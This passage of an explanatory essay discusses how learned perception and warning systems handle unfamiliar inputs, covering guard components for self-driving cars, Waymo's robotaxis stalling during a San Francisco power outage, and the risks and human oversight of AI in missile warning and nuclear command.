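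A guard could instead use radar and simple software without learning, as some automatic emergency brakes do. Such a guard can be assured, but it is crude. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency brakes, some of which use learned perception, were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at intersections. A brake that triggers too easily also causes problems, because the driving system has to avoid safe maneuvers that would set it off.

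There is still a good argument for simple guards. An accident can develop in countless ways, but in the last second a car can only brake or swerve, so a guard may not need to know what is in the road or how it got there. It does need to detect the obstacle in time and choose the right response, and engineers would have to show that it does. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several such guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit heavy traffic, while a guard that uses cameras to look further ahead and reduces the car's speed might suit a highway. Another assured component would have to select the right guard for the conditions.

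The guard could also have its own learned perception with an easier task. The driving system has to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian to predict where each will go, but the guard could treat both as objects and keep a safe distance from them. If the driving system classifies something ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the guard treats it as an obstacle, and the car can change lanes early. Bloomfield and Rushby say it is hard to provide credible assurance that the easier task makes the guard's perception more reliable. Separately trained models often make the same errors, so the guard and the driving system may both miss the same pedestrian.

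Some perception systems can also get a warning from their own predictions, by continually predicting what the sensors will register next and comparing this with what arrives. Suppose a car is tracking a vehicle ahead, and the vehicle vanishes. A white truck that the cameras have failed to separate from the clouds behind it may be blocking the view. The large prediction error can prompt a slower, more careful analysis, and the car can change lanes in the meantime. This check doesn't require pictures of white trucks against clouds, but it may not help with an object that the system misclassifies consistently from the start, because it detects only departures from the prediction. Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence for such designs and still want a conventional backup.

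### When nobody can take over

The easiest fallback is to hand control to a person. Lohn argues that detecting unfamiliar inputs therefore becomes less valuable as automation increases. A driver-assistance system can return control to the driver when its confidence falls, but a car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger. It has to swerve or stay on course, even when the input is unfamiliar. Lohn sees the same difficulty in military systems that have lost communications and in cyber defenses that act too fast for people to intervene.

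The automotive safety standard is less strict about failures that a driver can easily control. It rates a possible failure by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily someone can control it. For a potentially fatal failure in a common situation, the required safety level is B if the driver can easily control the car and D, the highest, if the driver can't. In Lohn's approximate conversion, the tolerable failure rate is one in 10 million hours at level B and one in 100 million at level D.

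Lohn accepts that a warning can still help a car with no driver. The car could give its camera less weight and rely more on radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. But it would then be relying on fewer sensors, and the warning gives little information about how badly the camera system is performing. If the car can't do without the camera, detecting unfamiliar inputs isn't enough, and its developers also have to measure how well the model works on them.

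Driverless cars can also fall back on stopping and asking for help. On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco and severely tested this fallback in the robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the failure affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point, and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

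According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. In one day, they crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections. The failure that day was not silent, because the cars sent requests, but so many did so at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service and had its cars pull over and park.

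The requests came together because they had a common cause. A fallback that works for one car may fail when many cars in a fleet need it at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 assistants can each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. At 600 requests an hour, few cars wait long. At 1,800 an hour, the backlog grows by 600 an hour, and after the first hour a new request takes half an hour to reach an assistant. Waymo's account does not give the actual number of requests or the length of the delays.

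Stanford CIS, a center for internet law and policy, notes that some stopped robotaxis also blocked others, and that remote assistance may have trouble clearing such a jam if it treats each car separately. Stopping can also endanger people outside the car. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the city's reports of dozens of earlier incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and that they worked in smaller outages. Its remedy is to tell the cars about regional power failures so that they can cross intersections more decisively. This seems sensible for dark traffic lights, which its engineers had already planned for, but it also gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake. The company would have no such information to send in a situation nobody had planned for.

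### Missile warning

American early-warning systems already use some automation to detect and track possible launches, while people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, presents the case for adding AI. Analysts may not be able to process the large amount of data fast enough in a crisis, and AI could help with this and reduce false alarms. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is probably a missile. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or recognize when a sensor is faulty.

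Finding faulty sensors is probably the most promising of these uses. Sensors break often enough to provide examples, and engineers can break more on purpose. Comparing heat signatures is less convincing as a safeguard, because in 1983 the Soviet system gave its highest rating to what was probably reflected sunlight. A learned system might separate sunlight from missile exhaust much better, but only tests with unusual reflections could show that.

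Developers have no real examples of the most important cases to train on. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, points out that crises and wars are rare and each tends to be unlike the others, so most training data will come from peacetime. Developers can simulate an attack, but the simulation will contain their own assumptions about how an enemy would behave.

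A good detector of unfamiliar inputs ought to flag a large nuclear attack, because such an attack would be unfamiliar. Operators therefore can't dismiss an attack alert just because the detector flagged its input. The flag isn't evidence of an attack either, since reflected sunlight or a new kind of rocket might also trigger it.

The right interpretation of data can also change while the data stay the same, which is called concept shift. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of a massive cyberattack. A model trained on peacetime data might learn that such an attack could justify a nuclear response, but in the middle of a major war, an enemy who chose a cyberattack over a missile strike might be trying to de-escalate. A detector that examines only the cyberattack data would find nothing unusual.

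Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of its Defense Support Program as it prepares to field a new missile-warning system. A model trained on the old satellites' images would face covariate shift, and developers would have to retest both the model and its detector on images from the new system.

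No fallback is plainly safe. The designers of a weak link can accept a dud because nobody needs the weapon to detonate in an accident. But nuclear forces as a whole have to respond to every valid order and never act without one, which McDonnell and colleagues call the "always/never dilemma". A warning system has a similar problem, because a missed attack and a false report of one could both be catastrophic. Even a sensor that shuts down when it detects a fault may not be safe. If a headquarters loses contact with several sensors, the cause could be a breakdown or the start of an attack, and McDonnell and colleagues warn that a system that wrongly classified the loss as an attack could push a leader toward escalation.

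The least dangerous response to a doubtful alert is probably to check other sensors and wait, but waiting as long as Petrov did would use up at least half of a missile's flight. Governments can make waiting safer by keeping nuclear forces that would survive an attack, so that leaders don't have to decide before they have confirmation. McDonnell and colleagues list the survival of nuclear forces and longer decision times among the areas where AI could reduce nuclear risk. Either might improve safety more than a better detector would, because it would improve the fallback.

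Current American proposals emphasize speed. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a request from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, for software that combines satellite images, radar, video and intelligence reports. The software has to display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It should attach a confidence score to each alert and be able to run with an analyst taking part in each decision, with a person supervising, or automatically. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

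These projects concern missile defense, not decisions to launch nuclear weapons. A higher false-alarm rate may be acceptable in missile defense, because a false alarm there may waste a scarce interceptor, while one in nuclear command could start a war. But the requirements Peck lists cover speed and accuracy, not how the confidence score should behave on unfamiliar data. If the same alerts reached the people who judge whether a nuclear attack has begun, they would need to know how the score behaves on such data.

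International debate has centered on human control. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In the text given in the NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026), the Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained. Governments may object to any outside regulation of their nuclear forces, so a vote against the resolution doesn't show that a country intends to automate its launch decisions.

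Human control also requires evidence to check an alert against. In both 1979 and 1983, officers could check the alarm against separate satellite and radar data. Software that merges every source into one scored alert could find patterns that people would miss. But unless officers can still examine each source separately, they may have no evidence for rejecting a false alert, even if they have full authority to reject it.
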